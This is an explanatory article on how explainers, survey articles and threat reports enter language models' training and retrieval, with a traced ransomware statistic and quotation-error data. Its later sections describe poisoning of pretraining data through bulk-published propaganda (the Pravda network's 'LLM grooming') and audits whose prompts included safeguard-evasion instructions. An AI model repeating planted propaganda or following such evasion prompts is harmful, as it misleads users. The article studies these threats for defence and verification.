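# Reliability of secondary explainers, survey articles and threat reports as training and reference material for language models

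## What secondary publications are and how they reach a language model

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it can continue a passage or answer a question fluently. Much of that text reports what other people found, including encyclopedia entries, newspaper explainers, surveys of the research literature and security companies' reports on hacking campaigns. Many systems also look up such pages when a user asks a question. Many of the pages are careful, but some contain a wrong figure, a lopsided comparison, a claim that its authors have since withdrawn, or a deliberate falsehood, and any of these can appear in a model's answer without being flagged.

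A primary source is the document in which the people who made or observed a finding, rule or event first record it, such as the paper that reports an experiment or the text of a statute. A secondary publication reports, summarises or interprets primary sources. A document can be both, as when a survey article is secondary for the experiments it describes and primary for its own count of how many papers used each method. It therefore makes more sense to classify each claim than the whole document, by asking whether the writers observed what they report or read it elsewhere.

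An explainer restates a finding, a law or an event in plain words for people who will not read the original. News organisations, encyclopedias, health sites, universities and companies publish explainers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong one. In OpenAI's explainer of that paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, a single chatbot gives three different wrong titles. OpenAI may have run the question again, and both versions show that models can give false answers. But somebody who had read only the explainer would describe the paper's test wrongly.

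Survey articles, written by researchers, review the literature on a subject. A good one gives an organized account of more papers than most people could read in a year.

A threat report describes hostile activity such as cyberattacks or influence campaigns. Its publisher may be a security company, an AI developer, a research institute or a government agency, and some publishers sell defences against the threats they describe. The report is a primary source for what the publisher's own analysts saw, but outsiders can rarely check those observations because often nobody else holds the logs of the attack. It is a secondary source for anything the analysts repeat from other firms or the press. A single paragraph can contain both kinds of statement.

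### Why model builders and readers want them

Explainers are shorter, less technical and easier to read than research papers. They are also free, whereas many papers are behind a paywall, and similar explainers usually appear on many other sites.

Model builders select for these qualities, sometimes directly. FineWeb-Edu is a large collection of web pages that a classifier, a small program for sorting texts, chose for their educational quality. It makes up 79% of the first-stage training text in *ModernELECTRA* (2026). That model is a compact encoder, which sorts and compares texts but does not chat, so the share may differ for chatbots. *Organize the Web* (2025) offers a reason for the preference. It sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then estimated which kinds a builder should add more of to raise scores on two standard tests. Science and technology pages suited MMLU, a set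 of exam-style questions, while tutorials suited HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short scene.

Paywalls can also keep a study out of a training corpus that includes free articles about it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, states that the project's crawler for academic PDFs does not bypass paywalls.

Readers also prefer the short version. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research study of Google's AI summaries, in which users clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

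### Three routes into an answer

In an invented example, a university group uses a language model to write 200 phishing emails (messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or money) and sends them through one commercial spam filter in March 2025. The filter lets 24 through. The group's paper is the primary source. A technology site then publishes an explainer with the accurate sentence "About 12% of AI-written phishing emails got past the spam filter".

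The explainer can reach a model through pretraining, the first stage of training. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in the text developers supply, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that developers add code, digitised books and academic papers. Makers of proprietary models usually disclose only basics such as the size of the corpus and its main sources, so the process is easier to study in Olmo 3.

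Its developers selected text from 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents in several steps, none of which tested whether a sentence was true. Rules on spam, length, repetition and language cut the collection to 38.8 billion documents, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. A classifier trained on good and bad examples then scored each page for quality. The good examples included ELI5, a collection of answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. When the developers drew the final training text, they discarded low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. In their illustrative curve, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% is included seven times.

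The phishing explainer should do well here because it is clean English prose and resembles the classifier's good examples. It may appear in the training data more than once. Deduplication will remove a copy on another site with a different header, but if nine other writers retell the study in their own words, all ten versions will probably remain.

Web pages make up about three quarters of the final Olmo 3 mix, academic documents 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together only 0.04%. The Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023, so it lacks corrections made from April 2023 onward, while the web pages run to the end of 2024. After training, the model no longer has the pages, only the parameters they helped to shape, so it may answer "about 12%" and be unable to show where the figure came from.

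Another route is a derived corpus, a dataset made by rewriting, summarising, extracting from or labelling existing documents. Builders use such datasets in pretraining and in finetuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A common method is to have one model rewrite web pages for another to learn from. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses prompts for either clear, Wikipedia-style prose or a question-and-answer conversation. Recent pretraining recipes use more and more rewritten text, according to *AFCS* (2026). One such dataset, FinePhrase, from the project behind *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), contains 486 billion tokens.

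Such a rewrite might turn the explainer's sentence into a question about how often AI phishing beats spam filters, with "12%" as the answer. The question no longer mentions the single filter or uses the past tense. *AFCS* identifies the step where this can happen, since an ordinary rewriting prompt doesn't explicitly specify which facts to keep.

Some methods go well beyond rewording. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model learns to write a new document on the same idea as an existing one. In one case, it turned a page of personal stories and questions about swollen eyes into an impersonal guide to treating the condition, which is in effect an explainer without an author.

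None of this seems to make models worse informed on average. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared two models with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One was trained on filtered web text alone, and the other on the same kind of text plus rewritten pages. Adding the rewritten pages raised accuracy on a group of general-knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, one measure of accuracy rose from 23.4% to 26.6%. However, these averages would not show whether a particular claim had lost its conditions.

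Retrieval, unlike training, happens when the user asks a question. The system turns the question into a search, selects some pages and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then writes an answer, often with links. It needs no new training for this, so an explainer can shape answers within hours of going online.

Huang and colleagues tested several systems on 11,000 real search questions. Wikipedia was the most cited site both in Google's AI summaries and in the answers of GPT-4o-mini with web search. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, against about 10% for Google's summaries. GPT-4o-mini typically cited three sources per answer. It is now an old and small model, so the percentages may have changed.

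Primary material makes up a larger share of citations in other counts. Wikipedia leads again in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), with 3.6% of all citations, but PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, follows at 3.3%; Healthline and Britannica are further down the top 25. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), official sites receive between 34% and 46% of citations on ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the variation between counts. According to the second paper, frequent citation does not prove influence on the answer. By its measure, encyclopedia pages had more influence on average than news pages.

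Retrieval may change the tone of an answer too. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" fell from 2.5% to 1.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text when it searched the web. The figure for Google's summaries was 1.0%, but a different model writes those, so search alone may not explain the gap. The comparison is between answers with and without search, so it does not show whether the model dropped caveats that were in the cited pages. Confident language was preserved according to the abstract, but in the paper's table words of certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7%.

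### Six ways for a claim to fail

The examples in the table are all invented, and all concern the phishing study.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported fact | The text states something that its source contradicts or does not support. | An explainer reports that 42 of the 200 messages got through. |
| Slanted framing | Each sentence may be true, but the choice of what to count, compare, stress or leave out misleads. | A threat report leads with the 24 messages and omits that 30 of 200 human-written ones also got through. |
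| Fabricated reference | The text cites a work that does not exist. | A survey article cites "Harlow and Singh, *Phishing at Scale* (2024)", which nobody wrote. |
| Superseded claim | A correction, a withdrawal or a newer finding has overtaken the claim. | An explainer still gives 24 a year after the group corrected its count to 15. |
| Planted content | Someone publishes a text so that models, search systems or readers will take up a false or slanted claim. | A rival vendor posts forty pages claiming that the filter misses nine messages in ten. |
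| Loss of context in reuse | Copying, rewriting or quoting strips away the conditions that made a claim true. | A training passage reads "AI phishing beats spam filters 12% of the time". |

Slanted framing and loss of context can produce the same misleading sentence. The writer chooses the slant, so it is already in the published document, but context can be lost later, when a data pipeline processes a sound document. The Olmo 3 developers, for instance, removed URL references from their academic PDFs, including some that a reader would follow to check a claim.

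Unlike the other failures, planted content is intentional, and it may contain several of them at once. People don't need their own website to plant it. In a sample of Common Crawl, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) counted 84,429 pages where people could post comments without creating an account.

### Copied errors and invented errors

Suppose a model's answer to a user includes the claim that 42 of the 200 messages got through. The number may have come from the faulty explainer, or the model may have made it up. Correcting the explainer could help only in the first case.

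Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods in general, which includes both cases, so the term alone doesn't show which one occurred. They note that another common definition covers only statements with no grounding in the training data or the user's prompt.

The paper uses the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" for errors that models copy from their training data. Large training corpora often contain numerous factual errors, according to the paper, and base models (models fresh from pretraining) may replicate them. The paper treats this point as self-evident and gives no formal analysis, but it cites earlier studies in which models repeated errors from their data. It also says that post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a base model's behaviour, reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Plenty of people know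 that those are false. Far fewer would recognise a wrong count in a specialist survey article, and the passage gives no reason to expect that post-training would remove it.

Their main result concerns invention, and it is less obvious. Even if the corpus contained no errors at all, they argue, pretraining would still lead to a model that produces some. The proof connects writing statements with judging them. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a judge, if one counts as valid every statement whose probability exceeds a certain threshold. Let err be the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv the rate at which it misjudges statements in a test set, half of them valid and half random errors ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

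err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Birthdays show what the formula implies. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the corpus never mentions somebody's birthday, no pattern helps, and a model that names a date anyway can judge the candidates hardly better than by tossing a coin. That puts err_iiv near one half and the error rate near 1.

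A single mention of a fact does not help a model much. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models seldom have trouble with facts that recur constantly, like Einstein's birthday, because repetition makes them less likely to invent an answer. Repetition presumably also helps a model learn a falsehood, such as a wrong figure that appears in ten explainers, although their theorem assumes clean data and does not cover that case.

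References are an exception. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of the argument, that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Models ought to get them right, because researchers list their papers on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should appear only once. The paper suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

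A language model can copy an error that an earlier model invented. For example, if an author pastes a model's nonexistent reference into a survey article and the article enters the next training corpus, the next model can learn the reference from a real document.

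## Tracing a claim back to its primary source

A wrong figure looks the same whether the writer misread a paper, copied another writer or pasted in something a language model made up. To tell which happened, a checker has to trace the figure back to the people who first recorded it. The steps below use the invented phishing study, in which one commercial spam filter let through 24 of 200 AI-written messages in March 2025.

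1. Isolate one checkable claim and copy its exact words. The sentence "AI phishing is booming and beats spam filters 12% of the time" makes two claims, and a source for one may not cover the other.
2. Follow the citation. If the cited page took the claim from somewhere else, follow that page's citation too, and go on until the trail reaches the people who made the observation.
3. Find the passage in their document that matches the claim. If no passage matches, write that down and do not settle for one on a similar subject.
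4. Compare the number, the population, the date, the conditions and the strength of the wording. Here the number holds up. However, the study covered 200 messages from one university group, on one filter, in one month, and "beats spam filters" turns that result into a general rule.
5. Record a verdict, together with the passage and the date of the check. Five verdicts cover most cases: supported, supported but with a condition missing, contradicted, no support in the cited source, and origin not found.

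The third step takes the most time and is tempting to skip. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, advise authors to read any paper they cite and not to quote from abstracts. An abstract can differ from the results it summarises, as it did for the figures on confident language in Huang and colleagues' study of search answers.

A verdict of "supported" means only that the writer reported the source correctly. As Baethge and Jergas point out, an accurate quotation of an invalid study still passes on a bad fact. The record therefore needs a second entry on whether the source had good grounds for the claim. The two entries can differ sharply, as in the ransomware example below.

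### When the chain ends early or runs in a circle

Suppose a new explainer cites a survey article for the 12%, the survey article cites a technology site, and the site cites nothing. The chain has ended in a secondary publication. A search for the number together with unusual details ("200 messages", "March 2025") may turn up the original paper, and the site's author may remember where the figure came from. If neither works, the verdict is "origin not found". Anyone who still wants to mention the figure should credit the technology site and add that it named no source. Citing the survey article instead would make the figure look better founded than it is. (A cited work that does not exist at all is a separate problem.)

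Sometimes the primary source exists, but the writer cites a review that describes it. Researchers call this a secondary quotation, and many count it as an error. Baethge and Jergas give three reasons: readers who look up the reference do not find the claim in its original form, the reviewers get credit for other people's data, and secondary quotations often contain errors of their own.

Circular citation is harder to spot because every page in the circle has a reference. Say a blogger takes the 12% from an encyclopedia entry that gives no source, and a year later an editor adds the blog post as the entry's reference. Each page now supports the other, although nobody involved has seen the study. A checker can break the circle by looking for the earliest dated version that contains the number, since Wikipedia keeps every past version of an entry and web archives keep old copies of many other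 pages. If that version cites a source, the chain continues from there. If it cites nothing, the two pages together provide no more evidence than a single unsourced claim.

The same reasoning applies whenever pages agree. Ten explainers that took a figure from one paper are one piece of evidence, so the useful count is the number of separate original sources.

### A ransomware statistic followed to its source

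Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published on 11 September 2025, Sivesind described a study of 2,800 ransomware incidents and wrote that 80.83% of them "were powered by artificial intelligence".

The article names the study, so the first step in tracing the claim is easy. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), subtitled "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", is a working paper (a draft circulated before peer review) from April 2025. Two of its four authors belong to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school. The other two work for Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk.

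The matching passage states that 80.83% of recorded events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". A threat actor is an attacker or a group of attackers. The paper lists groups it considers to be using AI and counts every attack by those groups. It presents no evidence about individual attacks, so the figure may include attacks made without AI.

| Point of comparison | Sivesind's article | Siegel and colleagues' paper |
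|---|---|---|
| Number | 80.83%, "more than 2,272" attacks | 2,272 of 2,811 events, which is 80.83% |
| Population | Ransomware incidents | Described as all recorded events, but the total equals the attacks of ten named groups |
| Date | 2023–2024 | Given as 2024 in one place and 2023–2024 in another; the counts are those of 2024 |
| Conditions | None | Every attack by a listed group counts, whatever tools the attackers used |
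| Strength of wording | AI "powered" the attacks | Groups that use AI carried out the attacks; the title and summary are stronger |

The population entry has to be worked out from the paper's figures. Near the front, the paper gives a total of 2,811 recorded ransomware events and names eight AI-using groups, whose attacks add up to 2,272. Some pages later, it lists yearly attack counts for ten groups, and the 2024 counts add up to exactly 2,811. The "total" is therefore almost certainly the number of attacks by those ten groups in 2024, excluding all other ransomware groups.

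Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199, account for the difference. Neither appears in the authors' list of actors that use AI, yet the heading above the ten groups labels them all "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. The authors also write that the top ten account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, which can't be true if those groups' attacks make up the total. An accurate explainer could have reported that eight of the ten groups, which the authors believe use AI, carried out 2,272 of the ten groups' 2,811 attacks in 2024.

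The working paper is a primary source for its own count, but its claims about whether groups such as LockBit and RansomHub use AI come from other publications. Each of the eight groups has a footnote, and those for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta cite advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. These four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 events, or three quarters. According to Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI.

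CISA's RansomHub advisory, *#StopRansomware* (2024), describes attackers who typically get in by ordinary methods, using phishing emails, known software flaws and passwords from earlier data breaches. The advisory also dates the group's start to February 2024, whereas the working paper counts 117 RansomHub attacks in 2023. RansomHub grew out of earlier operations called Cyclops and Knight, and the count may include their attacks, but the paper does not say so.

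LockBit has the largest count, at 815. CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023) describes it as a service whose many unconnected affiliates vary significantly in their methods of attack. Even firm proof that one affiliate used AI would therefore be weak evidence that the others did.

Of the other four footnotes, only two lead to pages with AI in the title. The Akira page predicts "AI-driven attacks in 2025", so it is an odd source for attacks in 2024. The FunkSec page calls FunkSec an "alleged" AI-powered group, and the group accounts for 74 of the 2,272 events, about 3%. The authors also cite a Microsoft blog post and a GitHub list as sources for a longer list of 29 actors, but they don't show which groups these sources cover.

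### What the critics got right, and how far the figure had spread

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont attacked the paper in late October 2025. Gooding quotes him calling it "absolutely ridiculous" and objecting that neither CISA nor any other cited source had reported that the ransomware group REvil used AI to set its demands. She adds that the paper provides no dataset and does not define "AI-enabled". In TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, recalls laughing at the title and even harder at the methodology.

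Beaumont and Gooding also object that the paper lists Emotet, malware that by their account disappeared years ago. The paper does give Emotet as an example of "AI-like features", and it describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered. These examples are evidence of careless work, but they do not affect the 80.83% because none of the three is among the eight groups whose attacks the paper counts. This objection is therefore weaker than those to the method and the footnotes.

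Critics' claims also need checking. Gooding writes that the paper she criticizes argues that AI is "now automating entire attack sequences" and cites CISA advisories as evidence. The paper cites a conference paper on industrial control systems for that sentence, and cites the advisories to support its list of groups. Gooding's main point holds despite this error.

Safe Security has a commercial interest in the figure. Gooding notes that the company markets an AI-driven platform, that the paper ends by urging companies to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, and that its references include Safe Security's own material. Techzine reports that Safe Security funds the collaboration and has two MIT professors on its board. This interest is a good reason to check the footnotes, though it doesn't prove the figure wrong.

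By then many outlets had repeated the figure. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, wrote that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure, which adds an unsupported claim about the remaining attacks. Mugglehead extended the figure to "the world's latest ransomware attacks". Cybersecurity News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* called the statistic shocking. Rosenquist (2025) at least linked directly to the paper. In fairness to all of them, the paper's own title included "AI-driven".

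A specific error repeated in two documents can connect them when neither cites the other, and this works for model answers as well as for articles. In the working paper's text, ALPHV has 155 attacks and BlackBasta 189, and the later yearly list agrees, but a table between the two has the numbers swapped. Sivesind also gives ALPHV 189, so the number probably came from that table.

After the criticism, MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the authors were working on a new version. TechRadar quotes his summary of the main points: AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies can prepare. The second point suggests that a way to measure AI use is still needed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper giving a percentage to two decimal places.

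MIT Sloan had also promoted the figure in its own article, titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to a report in The Register excerpted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The article, by Church, is now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. An editor's note says that MIT Sloan removed the references to the working paper, and in May 2026 it still described the paper as being updated.

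Most of the other articles stayed as they were. Neither Sivesind's article nor TechRadar's first one had a correction in March 2026, and in August 2026 Cybersecurity News still presented the figure as recent research. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* notes that the same TechRadar journalist wrote both the credulous article and the one about the withdrawal, and that the second neither mentions nor links to the first. A training corpus that included all these pages would contain the same unsupported claim in half a dozen wordings, and deduplication would probably not remove the repeats.

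In their coverage of the withdrawal, TechRadar and Techzine both mention, as a point against the figure, that Google's AI search summary had rejected it. Techzine describes the summary as a tool that automatically checks information. But the summary depends on the pages that Google's system retrieves, and those may well have included Beaumont's criticism, which would make the evidence circular. A checker should trace the summary's sources and not count it as independent evidence.

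The verdict on Sivesind's sentence is "supported but with a condition missing", because the number is in the paper but the article omits the rule for counting attacks. The verdict on the working paper's own claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks is "no support in the cited source". This does not show that the true share is low. Gooding contrasts the paper with a 2025 report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which describes criminals using AI for phishing and voice cloning but treats AI-driven malware as shown only in controlled demonstrations. Neither Gooding nor this exercise provides an alternative percentage.

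### One model, one test, two scores

The source in the ransomware case was unsound, but a writer can mislead readers just as badly by dropping a condition from a sound source. Suppose a nonprofit runs a test of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A language model needs a harness to take the test, which is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes back its moves and controls how much of the history it can see.

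In this invented case, the nonprofit publishes two scores for a new model on the same day. The model scores 60% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 90% on a harness with memory features that the model's developer designed. The nonprofit advises readers to use the standard result when they compare models.

An explainer that reports only the 90% gets the number, the model, the test and the date right but omits the conditions, which changes what a reader would conclude. If a rival model had scored 30% on the standard harness, the new model's comparable score would be double that, but the explainer's figure would be triple. A reader who saw the new model's two scores in separate articles might also think it had improved, although both scores date from the same day.

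Crediting the whole result to the harness in a headline would be the opposite mistake, since the same model scored 60% without its developer's features. Quoting only the lower score would be incomplete, because a company building a product on the model may well use those features.

The full claim is that the model scored 60% on the harness that all models share and 90% on one with its developer's own memory features. A builder who turns such a page into question-and-answer pairs should name the harness in the question, or the same question will have two contradictory answers.

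### How often citing texts misstate their sources

The ransomware paper attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so the case doesn't show how common such errors are. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers have checked references since the 1980s. They call any claim with a reference a quotation, even if it repeats none of the source's words. One early study found that an author had cited a source for "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The researchers classed this as a minor error. In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all, as when authors made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited works that never mentioned the condition.

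Baethge and Jergas combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors affect 8.0% of quotations and minor errors 7.8%. Secondary quotations, which also count towards the total, make up 5.3%, although only 18 studies reported them. These three rates add up to more than 16.9% because each estimate draws on a different set of studies. The error rate has not improved in four decades, and a journal's prestige is a poor predictor of it.

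Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The result also depends on how researchers count quotations. Many studies reported how many references they had checked but not how many quotations, and a paper often cites the same reference more than once. For 22 studies, Baethge and Jergas therefore estimated the number of quotations using an average of 1.56 per reference. The error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the studies that needed no estimate. They conclude that their overall figure is more likely too low than too high.

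Because of this change in counting, an explainer that compares the old and new error rates could wrongly suggest that quotations have become more accurate. Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a rate of 25.4%, compared with 16.9% now. When the authors applied the new method to the 28 older studies, the old rate came out at 17.0%, almost the same as the new one.

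It is unknown whether the rate holds for explainers, survey articles or threat reports. Most of the 46 studies examined original research articles, few looked at reviews, and Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of quotations on the web. Journalists work faster than medical researchers and usually without peer review, which suggests a higher rate, but they also cite fewer sources per article. The data end in 2022, before language models could have had much effect on the accuracy of references.

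In an earlier study by Baethge, which the 2025 paper summarises, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the message of the article and only 5% were negligible. Physicians and members of the public who don't study the narrow topic are less likely to notice these errors, according to Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017).

These rates help interpret a spot check. If errors occurred independently at 16.9%, a text with ten quotations would have an 84% chance of containing at least one error and a 57% chance of containing a major one. A single wrong quotation is therefore normal even in a peer-reviewed paper and is weak grounds for rejecting a whole document. Three major errors in ten quotations would be stronger grounds, because at the average rate only about one text in 25 should have that many.

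## Judging the framing and the figures of a threat report

A threat report's main figure often has no earlier source to trace, because the publisher made the observations. It may also be a correct count of something that few readers would have chosen to count. Six questions help to establish what it measures:

1. Who paid for the report, and what do they sell?
2. Which incidents was the publisher in a position to see?
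3. How did the publisher choose the cases, or the test questions?
4. What is the denominator, the total of which the percentage is a share?
5. What counts as a hit?
6. Has the publisher released enough for somebody else to repeat the work?

### What security companies choose to publish

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that security companies' free reports are mainly advertisements for their paid services. A company can't easily prove that its protection works, so it demonstrates skill by analysing a dramatic attack. Companies therefore favour attacks with a new technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. They have little reason to write about attacks on charities, activists and journalists, because these groups can rarely afford expensive protection and attackers can often use cheap, ordinary methods against them.

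One study collected 700 public threat reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them from companies. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware, although Citizen Lab, a university research group, had found spyware infrastructure in 51 countries by 2018.

The 13% does not by itself prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. The paper has something closer to a baseline for APT28, a hacking group attributed to Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, behind governments at 24%. In another campaign, the security company SecureWorks put civil society's share at 36%. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority.

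Maschmeyer and colleagues concede that independent researchers have their own bias, towards civil society. Deibert, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote an early Citizen Lab report, so the question about interests applies to this paper too.

Selection of this kind can give a model trained on thousands of threat reports a lopsided picture of who gets hacked, even if every report is accurate. Adding more reports from the same companies to the corpus would not correct it. Maschmeyer similarly warned human readers in Cybersecurity Dive that "a significant chunk of activity that may threaten your organization is missing".

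### The Pravda network and its 3.6 million articles

The same questions apply to reports on propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. (The older site Pravda.ru is separate.) VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, described the wider operation in *Portal Kombat* (2024). It counted at least 193 sites, none of which produced original content.

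The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, treats Pravda as one part of Portal Kombat and notes that VIGINUM first listed only five Pravda domains. By early 2025 the nonprofit had counted 97 sites across 182 domains and subdomains.

The best-known figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024. Nobody counted them. In the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025. The ten sites produced 2,134 articles, a mean of 213.4. Scaling up to 97 sites and to the 182.5 two-day periods in a year gives

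213.4 × 97 × 182.5 ≈ 3.78 million

The report gives a two-day total of 20,273, slightly below the total of about 20,700 implied by its own mean (213.4 × 97), but both totals are consistent with its claim of "more than 3.6 million" a year.

The small sample matters more. A single Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. The sample also missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, and adding it would raise the estimate to about 9 million a year. Both recalculations use deliberately skewed samples, but they show that "3.6" is far too precise. "Millions a year" is a fair summary, but "in 2024" is wrong because the figure is a yearly rate projected from a few days in 2025.

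Few people seem to read the network's articles. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites have poor formatting, unreliable scrolling and no search function. Its researchers inferred that the sites might be intended for machines, and they called the practice LLM grooming, meaning bulk publication in the hope that language models will absorb or cite the material.

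The report cautiously says that the network "may have been custom-built" for the purpose. It also considers two other explanations, mass saturation and the illusory truth effect (people's tendency to believe a claim they meet repeatedly).

### Two audits, 33% and 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's stories 33% of the time in its tests. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5%.

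| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three prompt styles | 13 neutral questions, each put to every chatbot eight times, half in Manchester and half in Bern |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as a hit | The answer repeats the claim, even if it adds a caveat urging caution | The answer confirms the claim |
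| Hits | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |
| Published materials | The method and some prompts, without results for each chatbot | All the prompts and the replication data |

The two groups found that chatbots linked to Pravda sites in broadly similar shares of answers, and these shares are much closer than the headline figures. The groups differ mainly on how often chatbots endorsed the false claims.

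The difference most likely comes from how the prompts were worded. NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts as an innocent user seeking facts, a third as a user who assumed the claim was true and asked for details, and a third as a "Malign Actor" who wanted misinformation. Some of the Malign Actor prompts included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. One NewsGuard prompt asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" He had not, because the platform was never available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim anyway. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

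NewsGuard's text does not break the results down by prompt style. If the innocent prompts produced hits 5% of the time, as in the other audit, the leading and malign prompts would need a rate of about 48% to bring the total to 151. That rate is plausible for prompts that presuppose or request a falsehood, so differences in prompt wording alone could explain the gap.

One example counts against such a simple explanation. Both audits included the same neutrally worded question about whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested said they had. But NewsGuard chose which examples to publish, so this one may not be typical.

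Malign prompts belong in an audit of how easily propagandists can misuse a chatbot, but not in an estimate of what an ordinary reader will see. NewsGuard describes its three prompt styles as reflecting how people use chatbots for news, but it gives no evidence that people use them equally often.

The coding rule probably explains less. The appendix by Alyukov and colleagues describes 30 answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim. Ten mentioned "conflicting reports" and another ten called the claim unverified. Counting all 20 as hits would raise the rate from 5% to 9.9%. Answers that hedged without citing Pravda could raise it further, but the appendix does not cover them.

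Topics, products and timing could also matter. Three of the 13 questions were about broad claims that major outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and these may have been easy for any chatbot. NewsGuard tested six products that the other study left out. Developers also had more than six weeks to react to NewsGuard's report. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains by the time of NewsGuard's May audit. Sadeghi is NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence and co-wrote the March report.

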